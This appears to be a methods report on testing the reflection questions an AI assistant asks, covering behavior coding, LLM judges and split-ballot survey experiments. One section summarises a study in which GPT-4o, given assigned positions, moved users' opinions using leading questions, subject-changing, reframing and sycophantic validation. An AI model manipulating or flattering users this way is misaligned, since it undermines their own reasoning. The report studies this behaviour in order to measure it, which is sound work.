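Coders should mark each follow-up, and the researcher should add them up afterward, so that coders don't have to judge whether the follow-up was unequal. If a user gave three reasons for staying and three for leaving, and the assistant pressed them on all three reasons for staying and none for leaving, the totals will show the imbalance.

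Ongena and Dijkstra describe developing a coding scheme as a process of repeated revision, because researchers may not know in advance which behaviors matter. A developer might find, for example, that users seldom object openly to a question and more often ignore it, and would then need to add a new code.

### A voice assistant coded by a language model

The nearest published example is about persuasion rather than reflection. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in the United Kingdom, before and after a short task, whether feminism had not gone far enough (0) or had gone too far (10). In three of the four randomly assigned groups, the task was a spoken conversation of about ten minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that has since been retired.

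In the non-directive arm, the researchers told the model only that the person wanted to discuss the question, and that it should be brief and keep the conversation going. In the two directive arms, they also asked it to hold a position "if tenable", which was that feminism had not gone far enough in one arm and that it had gone too far in the other. They didn't tell it to persuade anyone. People in the control arm recorded a short statement of their own views and talked to no one.

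| Arm | People | Average change in opinion | Estimated difference from control (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 164 | −0.22 | |
| Non-directive | 164 | −0.54 | −0.37 (−0.66 to −0.09) |
| "Not far enough" | 151 | −1.13 | −0.96 (−1.29 to −0.64) |
| "Too far" | 137 | +0.18 | +0.38 (0.14 to 0.62) |

Negative numbers mean a move toward "not far enough". The last column adjusts for people's starting opinions and applies to someone who began in the middle of the scale.

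Both assigned positions moved people in the expected direction, but the model was more than twice as effective when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough. It also moved people toward that view when it had no assigned position, and this effect was larger for people who began on the other side. The estimates imply a shift of about −0.6 for someone who began at 7 and −0.1 for someone who began at 3, but this difference did not hold up in an alternative analysis designed for scales with fixed ends.

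The results warrant some caution because they leave out 254 of the 870 people who passed an attention check at the start. Frantzi and colleagues attribute the dropout mainly to technical problems, and it did not differ significantly between arms, though the difference came close (p = 0.064). The "too far" arm was the smallest, and if some people left it because they disliked what they heard, its estimate could be too high.

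To find out what the model had been doing, the researchers coded six techniques:

- validation, or enthusiastic praise for the user's insight
- evidence, meaning facts or examples the user hadn't mentioned
- questions that presuppose a premise and guide the user to confirm it
- hedging, or cautious and humble-sounding language
- pivoting, or changing the subject to avoid a point
- reframing, which alters the meaning of what the user said or its supposed cause

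They also coded whether each technique strengthened or weakened the user's claim.

Validation and reframing occurred in nearly every conversation. Evidence occurred in 98 percent of conversations in the "not far enough" arm, 88 percent in the "too far" arm and 73 percent in the non-directive arm. The non-directive model therefore did much more than ask questions, so its effect on opinions can't be attributed to its questions.

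The odds of a leading question were about three times as high in the "too far" arm as in the "not far enough" arm. The non-directive arm did not differ clearly from either. In the "too far" arm, leading questions also tended to appear in the same conversations as evidence, and the model hedged and changed the subject more. Frantzi and colleagues interpret this as the model falling back on indirect argument when it had to defend a position that fitted poorly with its own tendencies.

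The arm with more leading questions moved people less, but this doesn't show that leading questions persuade less well than evidence. The researchers rightly call their coding results descriptive. They randomly assigned the position, not the questions, and the arms also differed in evidence, hedging and the arguments available for each side. Comparing conversations within an arm would not solve the problem, because the assistant chooses its questions in response to what the user says. For example, a user who is already wavering about a job may say so, which prompts the assistant to ask "What's holding you back?", and then announce that they are leaving. The transcript shows a leading question followed by a change of mind, but the change was under way before the question. Only randomly assigning the questions can separate their effect from changes that were already under way.

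People's impressions were no better a guide to influence. They rated the conversations about equally persuasive in all three arms, even though the arms shifted opinions by very different amounts. The researchers also coded sycophancy, defined as flattering or softening so much that the user's position went unchallenged. People found sycophantic conversations more persuasive, but sycophancy had no detectable link with how far their opinions moved.

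### Checking a language model as the coder

Hand-coding 452 conversations would have taken a long time, so Frantzi and colleagues used an LLM judge, a language model that codes or scores transcripts. They chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro because a model from the same family as GPT-4o might have shared its quirks. They also required the judge to quote the passages that justified each code, which is useful because a person can then check the coding.

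One researcher coded 57 transcripts by hand, used 38 of them to improve the judge's instructions and kept 19 for testing. On those 19, the judge agreed with the researcher 92 percent of the time on average across the six techniques, sycophancy and whether the model had addressed the user's reasons. A second member of the team coded the same 19 and agreed with the judge 90 percent of the time.

These averages hide a weakness in the code for leading questions, the one that matters most for reflection questions. Both people found leading questions in all 19 transcripts and the judge found them in 17, which is 89.5 percent agreement. Kappa is still 0, because a coder who always says yes will agree 17 times out of 19 with one who says yes 17 times, whatever the transcripts contain. The researchers note that kappa behaves badly when a code is nearly always present, and they also report an adjusted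 version of 0.79, but that is only the raw agreement on a different scale. Because every conversation in the test set contained a leading question, the test can't show whether the judge would recognize a conversation without one.

The difference between the arms was also measured with the judge's codes. If the judge caught 95 percent of leading questions in one arm and 85 percent in another, the measured gap would be 10 points even if the model had asked leading questions equally often in both. Nineteen transcripts across three arms are far too few to rule this out. The judge did better at deciding whether a leading question strengthened or weakened the user's claim, with kappas of 0.74 and 0.60 against the two people.

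A developer who wants to use an LLM judge on reflection questions could avoid most of these problems. Two people should code the test transcripts without seeing the judge's results. The test set should include many examples with and without each code, even if someone has to search for them, and enough from each version of the assistant to compare the judge's error rates across versions. Coding each question separately would also help. Frantzi and colleagues recorded only whether a technique occurred anywhere in a ten-minute conversation, so one leading question counted as much as a dozen.

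### Does the assistant question both sides equally hard?

The codes can be used for a mirrored test, which checks whether the assistant asks equally hard questions of users with opposite leanings. Suppose two users describe the same job offer in the same words, except that one writes "I'm leaning toward taking it" and the other writes "I'm leaning toward turning it down". If the assistant asks the first what they would miss about home, it should ask the second what they would miss out on in the new city.

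The voice study gives some reason to expect a failure. In the "too far" arm, the model addressed the reasons of 92 percent of the users who agreed with it but only 25 percent of those who disagreed. In the "not far enough" arm, the figures were 95 and 83 percent. However, the model had been assigned a position, and the figures measure whether it addressed people's reasons, not how hard it questioned them. The researchers could also barely test the code used to produce these figures. Among the 19 test transcripts, the judge found three in which the model had not addressed the user's reasons. One person agreed about two of them, and the other thought the model had addressed the reasons in all 19.

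A mirrored test of reflection questions is still a proposal, but an outside auditor could run a simple version without the developer's help:

1. Write several pairs of opening messages that differ only in which way the user leans.
2. Send each message to the assistant many times in new conversations, because its replies vary.
3. Remove the user's messages and have coders mark each of the assistant's questions as challenging the case for leaving, challenging the case for staying, or neither. Coders who can't see which way the user leaned can't favor one side.
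4. Put the leanings back and compare how often the assistant challenged each kind of user.

If the assistant challenged 35 of 50 users who leaned toward leaving and 15 of 50 who leaned toward staying, the gap would be far too large to attribute to chance. The auditor should report both rates as well as the gap, since an assistant that never challenged anyone would show no gap.

This version covers only the assistant's first reply, because after that the user's answers would have to differ. A developer could study whole conversations by sorting real users according to their pre-measures. But users who lean toward leaving their job also differ from those who lean toward staying in other ways, such as age or how much they dislike the job, and the assistant may be responding to those differences.

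Equal questioning isn't always right, either. Someone about to resign and move a family may find that hard to reverse, while someone who turns down an offer can often look for another one next year. A thoughtful friend might press the first person harder. A developer who wants its assistant to do the same should say so before running the test, so that nobody can invent the reason afterward to excuse unequal questioning.

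## How does a split-ballot experiment measure the effect of wording?

An auditor can find that an assistant questions one kind of user harder than another without knowing whether this changes anyone's mind. Survey researchers test their own questions with split-ballot experiments, which show whether the wording changes the answers and by roughly how much, but not which wording is better.

### Two ways to ask about a speech

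In 1941 Donald Rugg reported an experiment in which half of a sample answered the question "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" The other half got the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". In the first group, 62 percent said no to allowing the speeches, but in the second only 46 percent said yes to forbidding them, although the two answers would seem to mean the same thing. These figures come from *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014). Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* gives 75 and 54 percent for the same experiment, apparently because it leaves out people with no opinion.

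Rugg could attribute the gap to the verb because chance decided who got which question. A researcher can flip a coin for each person, use the last digit of their phone number or let a computer choose. Apart from luck, the two halves then have the same mix of ages, political views and temperaments, including traits that nobody measured. If their answers differ by more than luck would produce, the wording is the only explanation left. In Pew Research Center's *'Good jobs' vs. 'jobs'*, for example, 60 percent of one random half of the Americans surveyed said that plenty of jobs were available in their community, while 48 percent of the other half said the same of "good jobs".

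Cognitive interviews can't measure the effect of wording, because a person who has answered one version of a question can't answer the other without being influenced by the first. Coded transcripts can't either, because an assistant chooses its questions in response to the user.

In the 1970s Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser tested the effect of leaving one side of a question unstated. They asked Americans whether, in a serious fuel shortage that winter, "there should be a law requiring people to lower the heat in their homes". For half of the sample they added "or do you oppose such a law?" *Comparing the Quality of Data Obtained by Minimally Balanced and Fully Balanced Attitude Questions* (Shaeffer, Krosnick and colleagues, 2005) reports that support was 38.3 percent without the added words and 29.4 percent with them, although everyone presumably knew that they could oppose a law.

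Adding a third option can matter even more. Pew Research Center asked whether President Trump or the Democratic leaders in Congress should take the lead in solving the nation's problems. When "both" was among the answers, 54 percent chose it.

### Do wording effects hold for everyone?

Randomly assigning people to versions of a question supports the claim that the wording made a difference among the people tested. Random sampling, which determines who takes part, supports the further claim that the result holds for a wider population.

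*Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) shows why a wording effect found in one country may not appear in another. In 1974 Schuman and Presser asked some Americans whether someone who opposed all religion should be "allowed to speak" in their community, and others whether that person should be "allowed the freedom to speak". The extra words raised approval from 65.8 to 71.7 percent. Silber and colleagues repeated the experiment between 2013 and 2015 with 23,370 people randomly sampled from 11 countries. The extra words raised approval in the United States (by 2.8 points this time), Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Taiwan, but made no reliable difference in the other six countries. The effect tended to be larger where people valued being free more, although the researchers could check this directly in only eight countries. Approval was already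 between 79 and 94 percent without the extra words, which left little room for an increase.

*Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (2010), which combines many such experiments, found that the gap between "forbid" and "allow" was large on average but differed widely from question to question. Frankovic describes a 1989 survey with almost no gap, in which 34 percent of Americans would forbid a speech by an admitted communist and 35 percent would not allow it.

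Klein and colleagues reran Rugg's experiment in 36 samples and found a significant difference in 97 percent of them. But their test statistic implies a gap of at least 65 points between the two versions, about four times Rugg's, which is probably too large for the verb alone to have caused. The analysis may have compared the "yes" answers to both questions, which would differ widely even if "allow" and "forbid" were perfect opposites.

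### How big a difference can an experiment detect?

Fowler (2004), in *More on the value of split ballots*, tested two ways of finding out whether someone had ever been a drinker. Of 77 people asked whether they had ever had at least 12 drinks in any one year, 71 percent said yes. Of 79 people asked whether they had ever averaged more than one drink a month in any one year, 53 percent did. If p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of people, the difference d is:

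d = p₁ − p₂ = 0.71 − 0.53 = 0.18

The standard error measures how much this difference would typically vary by luck if the researcher repeated the experiment with new people:

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂) = √(0.71 × 0.29/77 + 0.53 × 0.47/79) ≈ 0.076

The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference:

0.18 ± 1.96 × 0.076 ≈ 0.03 to 0.33

The interval excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the true effect of the wording could be anywhere from 3 to 33 points.

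Researchers should also work out, before they begin, how small a difference the experiment could reliably detect. The usual standard is 80 percent power, meaning that the experiment would give a statistically significant result four times in five if the true difference were that large. With n people in each group and a typical proportion p, the formula is:

detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

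The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and 0.84, which gives 80 percent power. Fowler had about 75 people per version in most of his tests, enough to detect a difference of about 23 points when answers are near 50 percent. In one test he had about 340 per version, which lowers the detectable difference to about 11 points.

Rearranging the formula gives the number of people needed in each group to detect a chosen difference δ:

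n ≈ 15.7 × p(1 − p)/δ²

With answers near 50 percent, a researcher needs about 100 people per version to detect a difference of 20 points, 400 for 10 points, 1,600 for 5 points and 10,000 for 2 points. Detecting the fuel-shortage effect of 8.9 points would take about 440 people per version, fewer than if answers had been near 50 percent. With 75 per version, Schuman and Presser would have had only about a one-in-five chance of a significant result.

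Small samples can hide a real effect. In a 1948 experiment on question order, 37 percent of Americans said that the United States should admit communist news reporters. The figure was 73 percent among people who had first been asked whether a communist country should admit American reporters. Klein and colleagues reran this experiment too, replacing the communist countries with North Korea or another suitable country. Most of their 36 samples had between 80 and 200 people, and only 36 percent of the samples showed a significant effect in the expected direction. When the researchers combined all 6,276 people, the effect was clear.

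Larger samples can be quick to collect. NORC's *An Alternative Approach to Testing Survey Questions* describes how the survey organization tests wordings on a general survey of 1,000 American adults and gets results in seven to ten business days. With two groups of 500, it can detect a difference of about 9 points. NORC still recommends interviews when there is time. Rothgeb's *A Valuable Vehicle for Question Testing in a Field Environment* explains that the US Census Bureau usually tested its questions in cognitive interviews, and that a telephone survey it set up in 1999 purely for research let it add split-sample experiments.

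### What Fowler's six experiments found

Fowler interviewed volunteers about a set of health questions and wrote an alternative to each one in which he found problems. In his experiments, he then randomly assigned people to one version or the other.

| Subject | First version | Second version | Result (first against second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever a drinker | At least 12 drinks in any one year | Average of more than one drink a month in any one year | 71% against 53% said yes |
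| Days of drinking | Number of days in the last 30 | Days per week, month or year over the past year | Average of 2.6 against 5.3 days a month |
| Strenuous tasks at home in the last 30 days | With examples, such as chopping wood | Without examples | Average of 4.7 against 2.7 days |
| Last dental visit | Lists types of dentist, such as orthodontists | Asks about "any type of dental care" | 60% against 57% within six months (not significant) |
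| Chronic illness | Begins with conditions that have lasted three months | Begins with doctor visits and prescriptions | 38% against 56% have one |
| Injury caused by own driving | One question | Three questions, each adding one condition | 8% against 2% said yes |

The two questions about drinks in a year should get almost identical answers, since 12 drinks a year is one a month. Only someone who had exactly 12 would qualify under the first version but not the second. Fowler thinks some people took the second version to require a drink every month.

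Giving examples increased the number of strenuous days people reported but made no detectable difference to dental visits. Fowler doubts that even a skilled question designer could have predicted both results. He may be right, but the dental comparison is weak. The first version asked when people had last seen or talked to a dentist, while the second asked when they had last gone to a dentist's office, so the examples weren't the only thing that changed. The 3-point difference also has a confidence interval from about −12 to +18 points, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect.

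The chronic illness result is much firmer. The difference is also 18 points, but this test had 340 people per version, so the interval runs only from about 11 to 25 points. Fowler already knew from interviews that people disagreed about what counts as a "physical or medical condition", and he suspected that many were leaving conditions out. The experiment measured the effect of rewording, which raised the number of people classed as chronically ill by nearly half.

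The driving result is the least certain. Fowler reports it as significant at the 5 percent level, but a standard two-sided test on his percentages gives a p-value (the chance of a gap at least this large if the wording made no difference) of about 0.08. The gap is between about six people in one group and one or two in the other. Fowler also chose the six pairs to illustrate how hard wording effects are to predict, so they don't show how often rewording a question matters.

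### Testing several changes at once

Researchers often want to vary both the wording and the order of questions. A factorial design does this by testing every combination. For example, a researcher could combine Rugg's verbs with the two question orders from the experiment on reporters. Half of the participants would be asked whether the United States should "allow" communist reporters and half whether it should "forbid" them. Within each half, participants would be randomly assigned to get this question before or after the one about American reporters abroad, which makes four versions.

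With 400 people, each of the four versions goes to 100. To measure the effect of the verb, the researcher compares the 200 people who got "allow" with the 200 who got "forbid". To measure the effect of the order, the researcher compares the same 400 people grouped by order. Two separate experiments would need 800 people for the same precision.

The design can also show whether the verb matters more in one order than in the other, which is called an interaction. An interaction is harder to detect because it is a difference between two differences, each based on half of the people, so its standard error is twice that of the overall effect of the verb or the order. With 400 people, the experiment can reliably detect an overall effect of about 14 points, but it can reliably detect an interaction only if the verb's effect differs by about 28 points between the two orders. Detecting a 14-point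 interaction would take 1,600 people.

*Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* describes a factorial experiment that is more relevant to developers of assistants, because it measured how far people's views moved. The researchers asked 151 Polish-speaking participants, mostly students, for their attitude toward either forbidding or allowing barbecues in public parks. The participants then read either strong or weak arguments on both sides and gave their attitude again. In this experiment and two others, with 655 people in all, attitudes changed more when the question was about forbidding. The researchers suggest that the word "forbid" makes people more cautious and so more willing to consider arguments they disagree with. But the participants read arguments that the researchers had written, whereas a user who answers a reflection question has to come up with their own.

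Each factor adds comparisons, and each comparison adds a chance of a false alarm. When wording makes no difference at all, a test at the usual 5 percent level will still report one time in 20 that it does. For k independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95^k

Three factors with two versions each produce seven effects to test: one for each factor, one for each pair of factors and one for all three together. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 30 percent with seven tests and 64 percent with 20.

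The project by Klein and colleagues contains two likely examples. They retested a claim that people express more conservative views after seeing photographs that include the American flag, and another that people defend the existing social system more after seeing a faint picture of money. They found neither effect when they combined all the samples. But one of the 25 American samples gave a significant result for the flag, in the opposite direction to the claim, and one of the 36 samples gave a significant result for money. A researcher who had collected only that money sample could have published the result as a confirmation.

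The best protection against false positives is to choose one main comparison before collecting any data. A researcher who cares equally about several comparisons can divide the 5 percent significance level among them. With seven tests, each then has to meet a threshold of about 0.7 percent, and keeping the same power takes nearly 60 percent more people. A researcher can also treat an unexpected difference as a lead and test it again on new people.

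### Which version is better?

Rugg's experiment showed that his two questions weren't equivalent, but it couldn't show whether 62 or 46 percent was the better estimate of how many Americans wanted to stop the speeches.

Later researchers tried to explain the gap. *Not forbidding isn’t allowing*, which reports four experiments with 1,008 German adults, attributes it to people who don't care much either way. They don't want to endorse forbidding something or allowing it, so they say no to whichever question they get. If this is right, the two figures differ because indifferent people are counted as against forbidding in one and against allowing in the other. Holleman (1999) found that, despite the different percentages, answers to both kinds of question reflect the same underlying attitude. *The Meanings of ‘Yes’ and ‘No’. An Explanation for the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* likewise concludes that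 the two questions are equally valid, because people with similar attitudes translate them into different answers depending on the verb, so it may be a mistake to ask which percentage is the true one.

Researchers can draw firmer conclusions when they can check answers against an outside source. For a question about doctor visits, they could use medical records, as the Scottish organ donation trial used the donor register. Fowler had no such records for his questions and relied on what people had told him in interviews. He is confident that the longer series of questions about driving injuries is better, because people who got the single question hadn't taken in all its conditions.

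Opinions can't be checked against records, so survey researchers often judge a question by its concurrent validity, which is how well answers to it predict answers to related questions. Careless or confused answers add random error, which weakens the link between answers. If answers to version A predict people's related opinions better than answers to version B do, version A is probably the better measure.

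Shaeffer and colleagues used this test to find out how fully a balanced question needs to state the second side of an issue. A balanced question mentions both sides, as the longer fuel-shortage question did. The pollster Stanley Payne had warned in 1951 that adding "or not" might not give the negative side a fair hearing. The researchers asked half of a national sample whether the US government "is or is not doing enough" to protect citizens' rights in the war on terrorism. They asked the other half a version that stated both positions in full.

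The longer version made no detectable difference to the percentages. In June 2002, 67.4 percent of people who got the short version and 66.5 percent of those who got the long one said the government was doing enough. In a second survey that December, the figures were 64.2 and 63.6 percent. Together, the two surveys make a gap of more than about 5 points unlikely.

The first survey checked concurrent validity against whether people thought the country should do more to prevent terrorist attacks. Those who thought the government was neglecting rights had 5.6 times the odds of wanting more done if they got the short version, and 4.2 times the odds if they got the long version. Chance could easily produce a gap of this size.

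The second survey had eight criterion questions. The link was stronger with the long version for five of them and with the short version for three, but only one of the eight differences was significant. People who thought the government was neglecting rights were more likely to say that President Bush had not made the country safer, and this link was stronger with the long version (8.6 times the odds, against 3.7). However, eight tests will produce at least one false alarm about a third of the time even if the versions are equally good. When the researchers combined all eight, the overall effect was practically zero (p = 0.69). They concluded that the short version is as good and saves time, but noted that they had tested only one question.

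Their evidence supports the short version, but less strongly than the percentages alone might suggest. Comparing how well two versions predict something else is a test for an interaction, which can miss a moderate difference even with a thousand people. The criterion questions also measure opinions, with their own errors. Several were about President Bush, so if the longer question had made people think of him, their answers would have predicted those criteria better without measuring their views on citizens' rights more accurately.

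The choice between versions also depends on what the researcher wants to know. Silber and colleagues found that adding "the freedom" changed the percentage who would allow the speech in some countries but hardly changed how the 11 countries compared with one another (the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.90). Either version would therefore do for finding out where people are most tolerant of such speeches. The choice matters more for estimating how many people in Germany would allow one, because the two versions give answers 4 to 8 percentage points apart.

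## Do the pretesting methods agree about which questions are faulty?

A split-ballot experiment can need hundreds of people for each pair of wordings, so a developer can't run one on every question an assistant might ask. Cheaper pretests can help decide which questions need work. But when researchers tried several methods on the same questions, the methods often identified different ones as faulty, so passing a single pretest is only weak evidence that a question is sound.

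### Four methods, one questionnaire

In the classic comparison, Presser and Blair (1994) tested one questionnaire with a conventional pretest, behavior coding, cognitive interviews and expert panels. They repeated each method to see whether it would give the same results. The expert panels found the most problems and cost the least.

According to the summary by Yan, Kreuter and Tourangeau (2012) in *Evaluating Survey Questions*, the conventional pretest and behavior coding found the most problems for interviewers, while the experts and the cognitive interviews found the most faults that would make answers hard to analyze. Behavior coding gave the most consistent results when repeated. But researchers couldn't tell from the codes why a question caused trouble, or whether people had misunderstood it or had understood it and struggled to answer.

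Hughes (2004), in *Comparing Pretesting Methods*, says that in the same study behavior coding, not cognitive interviews, found the analysis faults. Yan and colleagues' account is more plausible, because a record of what people say when they answer shows little about whether an analyst can use the answer.

### Similar counts, different questions

Presser and Blair used different people for each method, so the people may have caused some of the disagreement. In *Questionnaire Pretesting Methods*, Rothgeb, Willis and Forsyth (2005) separated the effects of people and method by having three research organizations each apply the same three methods to 83 questions about household expenses, travel and the environment. The methods were a researcher's own review, a 26-item checklist applied to each question, and cognitive interviews.

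The checklist flagged 98 percent of the questions, so it didn't help in choosing which to fix. The reviews flagged 52 percent and the interviews 49 percent, but often not the same ones, and the correlation between the two was only 0.27. Each organization flagged about two-thirds of the questions across the three methods, but the correlations between their choices were only 0.34 to 0.38.

Small samples probably explain part of the disagreement between organizations, because each interviewed only three people about each question. If a fault affects three people in ten and an interviewer notices it half the time, three interviews have a 39 percent chance of catching it. Two equally good organizations would then disagree about the fault nearly half the time.

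In a follow-up that Yan and colleagues summarize, Forsyth, Rothgeb and Willis gave the original questions to some people in a telephone survey and revised versions to others. Questions that had looked troublesome in the pretests did cause more trouble in the survey. Interviewers reported that the revised questions caused fewer problems for respondents but more for themselves, and the falls in unanswered questions and coded problems were not significant.

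### What each method missed about computer crime

Hughes compared three methods on questions that the US Census Bureau was considering for a national crime survey. She had summaries of 20 cognitive interviews, coded recordings of 111 survey interviews, and debriefing answers from 1,644 people who had used a computer in the past six months. In a debriefing, interviewers end a real survey with a few questions about how people understood the earlier ones. The survey's sponsors limited the length of the debriefing, so Hughes could compare all three methods on only three questions.

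| Subject of the question | Cognitive interviews | Behavior coding | Debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of computers the person has access to | 10 of 20 had trouble, mostly with "access" | 17 of 104 asked for clarification or gave an inadequate or doubtful answer | No sign of trouble |
| Threats of harm received online | No trouble | 2 of 86 | 5 of the 6 people who described an incident had not been threatened |
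| Unrequested lewd or obscene messages | 18 of 20 had trouble | 9 of 87 | 25 of 29 had counted spam |

Behavior coding missed the worst fault. The sponsors wanted to count only obscene messages sent to the respondent personally, but the wording didn't rule out spam. Most people therefore misunderstood the question without realizing it, so they answered clearly and had no reason to ask for help. Cannell and colleagues had found the same weakness in behavior coding when they tested health questions.

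The cognitive interviews did not reveal the fault in the question about threats. Participants had no great difficulty when the interviewer asked what the phrase meant. The fault appeared only when people who had answered yes described what had happened, and one of them had only met someone online who insulted California. Only eight of the 1,644 people answered yes, and at that rate a sample of 20 would have about a 9 percent chance of including at least one.

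The debriefing probably missed the fault in "access" because it covered the computers people had counted and not the ones they had left out. Of those who had counted any computers, 96 percent had included one at home and 38 percent one at work. Hughes took this variety as a sign that people understood the question, but the figures don't show how many people could use a computer at work and left it out.

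Hughes chose questions that had already caused trouble in an earlier round of cognitive interviews, so her study can't show how often the methods disagree in general. It does show that testers need to know what a question is for, since nobody could have called spam a wrong answer without knowing what the sponsors wanted. Before testing "What would you regret missing if you stayed?", a developer should write down whether "stayed" means for good or until the next offer. An outside auditor who doesn't know the developer's intention can report that users read the question in two ways, but can't tell which reading is wrong.

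### Which method is right?

When two methods disagree, a researcher needs other evidence to decide between them. Yan and colleagues used reliability, or how consistently people answer the same question when asked again weeks later, and concurrent validity, the measure Shaeffer and colleagues had used to compare their two balanced questions. They tested 15 questions in five sets of three, each on one subject. Four experts rated the questions, 45 people took part in cognitive interviews (15 for each question), and another 5,410 answered the questions in online surveys.

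They also used latent class analysis, a statistical technique that estimates, from the pattern of people's answers to several questions on one subject, how often each question misclassifies them. It needs no outside records, but it assumes that the errors in those answers are unrelated to one another.

The methods sometimes reached opposite conclusions. One of three diet questions asked people to rate their concern about their diet from 0 to 9, and another asked whether they cared about it strongly, somewhat, a little or not at all. The rating scale caused problems in 60 percent of the cognitive interviews, while the worded options caused none. The validity measure also favored the worded options, but latent class analysis ranked the rating scale best of the three and the worded options worst. This disagreement probably counts against latent class analysis, because when the same researchers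 checked it against university records in an earlier study, it identified the worst question correctly but often got the size of the errors badly wrong.

Across the 15 questions, those that caused more problems in the cognitive interviews tended to have lower validity (a correlation of −0.56). This is some of the best evidence that cognitive interviews find faults that matter, but with only 15 questions the true correlation could be from about −0.07 to −0.83. Questions that the experts rated as worse did not tend to have lower validity.

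The researchers also deliberately spoiled one question in each of two sets. In one set they replaced "willing to help their neighbors" with the vaguer "willing to help other people". The spoiled question ranked worst only in the cognitive interviews, where six of 15 people had trouble with it, compared with four of 15 and three of 14 for the other two questions in the set. Chance could easily produce that difference. No method picked out the spoiled question in the other set, which was about reading books.

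People using the same method agreed only weakly with one another. Yan and colleagues compared the three interviewers who had each done at least seven interviews, and the correlations between the problems they found on each question ranged from 0.14 to 0.33. The experts agreed slightly more, with a median correlation of 0.36.

Maitland (2015), in *A Comparison of Ex-ante, Laboratory, and Field Methods for Evaluating Survey Questions*, asked which methods predict what happens in a real survey. For questions whose answers researchers had checked against records, expert review alone accounted for 36 percent of the differences in accuracy between questions, cognitive interviews alone for 7 percent, and the two together for 41 percent.

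Maitland used five methods to predict four signs of trouble with 88 questions in a telephone survey. Cognitive interviews were the best predictor of unanswered questions and among the best predictors of inadequate answers and requests for clarification. A checklist best predicted how long people took to answer, and adding the other methods did not improve that prediction. Combining methods improved the other three predictions.

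Expert review did well in Maitland's comparison with records but poorly against the validity measure that Yan and colleagues used. The kind of question may explain the difference, since records exist only for facts, such as doctor visits, and most of the 15 questions Yan and colleagues tested were about opinions and habits. No record can show whether a user reached the right conclusion about a job, so experts' success with factual questions may not carry over to reflection questions.

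### What passing a pretest is worth

Passing a single pretest is weak evidence that a question is sound. In a hypothetical example, a developer tests 200 questions, half of them faulty, with a method that flags 60 percent of the faulty ones and 30 percent of the sound ones. The method passes 40 faulty questions and 70 sound ones, so 36 percent of the questions that passed are faulty.

The developer then tests those 110 questions with a second method that has the same success rates and makes unrelated mistakes. Sixteen faulty questions and 49 sound ones pass, so about a quarter of the questions that passed both tests are faulty. A question that both methods flag has an 80 percent chance of being faulty.

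Pretesting methods make some of the same mistakes, so adding a second method will usually help less than it would if their mistakes were independent. Cognitive interviews with 20 people and behavior coding of 86 recordings both missed the fault in the question about threats because almost nobody had a threat to report. An auditor who reports finding no faults should say how many people took part and which faults the method could have found.

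### In what order should a developer use the methods?

Fowler's 1992 study is a good model for combining methods. Special pretests had found at least one poorly defined term in each of seven questions from national health surveys, and Fowler rewrote the questions to make the definitions clear. The revised questions produced significantly different estimates, and he concluded that unclear terms are likely to bias survey results. The case that the new estimates were better rests on the pretests, which had shown how people misread the old questions.

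A developer whose assistant is already in use can follow the same sequence. Coders search past conversations for questions that users query or object to, interviews show what users took those questions to mean, and a split-ballot experiment compares the old wording with the new. An outside auditor with transcripts can also start with coding, but the developer would have to run the experiment on the live assistant.

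A new question has no conversations to code, so it makes sense to begin with the methods that need the least data. *Evaluation Procedures for Survey Questions* (Saris, 2012) suggests first considering what each method requires, starting with those that need no data collection.

| Step | What the developer does | Decision it feeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Expert review | Writes down what each question is meant to ask, then has at least two experienced people review it separately, perhaps after a first screening with simulated users | Which obvious faults to fix now, and which questions to test on people |
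| 2. Cognitive interviews | Interviews people who face the kind of decision the question is about | Whether to keep, reword or drop the question |
| 3. Behavior coding | Codes a few hundred trial conversations | Which questions to take back to interviews because users often query them, object to them or ignore them |
| 4. Split-ballot experiment | Randomly assigns users to the old or new wording and records their conclusions, then asks a few debriefing questions | Whether the rewording changes conclusions enough to matter, and whether users now understand the question as intended |

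The developer should decide before each step what result would lead to a change. Otherwise, they will be tempted to keep a favorite question by citing whichever method found no fault in it. When methods disagree, the developer can check whether the one that found nothing could have detected the fault. If behavior coding finds no trouble with "if you stayed" but six of 15 interview participants thought it meant one more year, the interviews should count for more, because behavior coding misses misreadings that don't show in the conversation.

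Even a question that passes the first three steps may need the experiment. Users could understand both "What would you regret missing if you stayed?" and "What would you regret losing if you left?" as the developer intended, answer without complaint, and still reach different conclusions depending on which one they were asked. The developer can't run an experiment on every question, so it should first test those that users are asked often or when they are close to a decision that is hard to reverse, whether or not the earlier steps found a fault.

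## How can a split-ballot experiment be run on an assistant that writes its own questions?

In a survey experiment, the researcher writes both versions of a question, and everyone in a group reads the same words. An assistant writes a new question for each user, and its next question depends on the user's reply. A researcher must therefore choose whether to randomize a question or the instructions that guide the assistant's questions. The design proposed below borrows from trials of reflective assistants.

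As in the cognitive interviews, users mark where they stand on a job offer, from 0 (certain to stay) to 100 (certain to leave), before and after they talk with the assistant. The offers should be real. People who imagine an offer are easy to recruit, but they lose nothing by changing their minds. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of political scientists, warns that effects found in surveys may not carry over to real life. It cites a study in which information about corruption affected support for politicians very differently in survey experiments and in field experiments in the same setting.

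### Fixing the question or fixing the instruction

To test a fixed question, the researcher's software waits until the user has described the offer and sent, say, a third message. It then randomly picks one of the two regret questions and sends it in place of the model's reply. Afterward the assistant continues as usual, with the inserted question in its record of the chat. Because the software picks the question at that moment, all users are treated the same way until then, and those who quit earlier don't count as dropouts from either arm.

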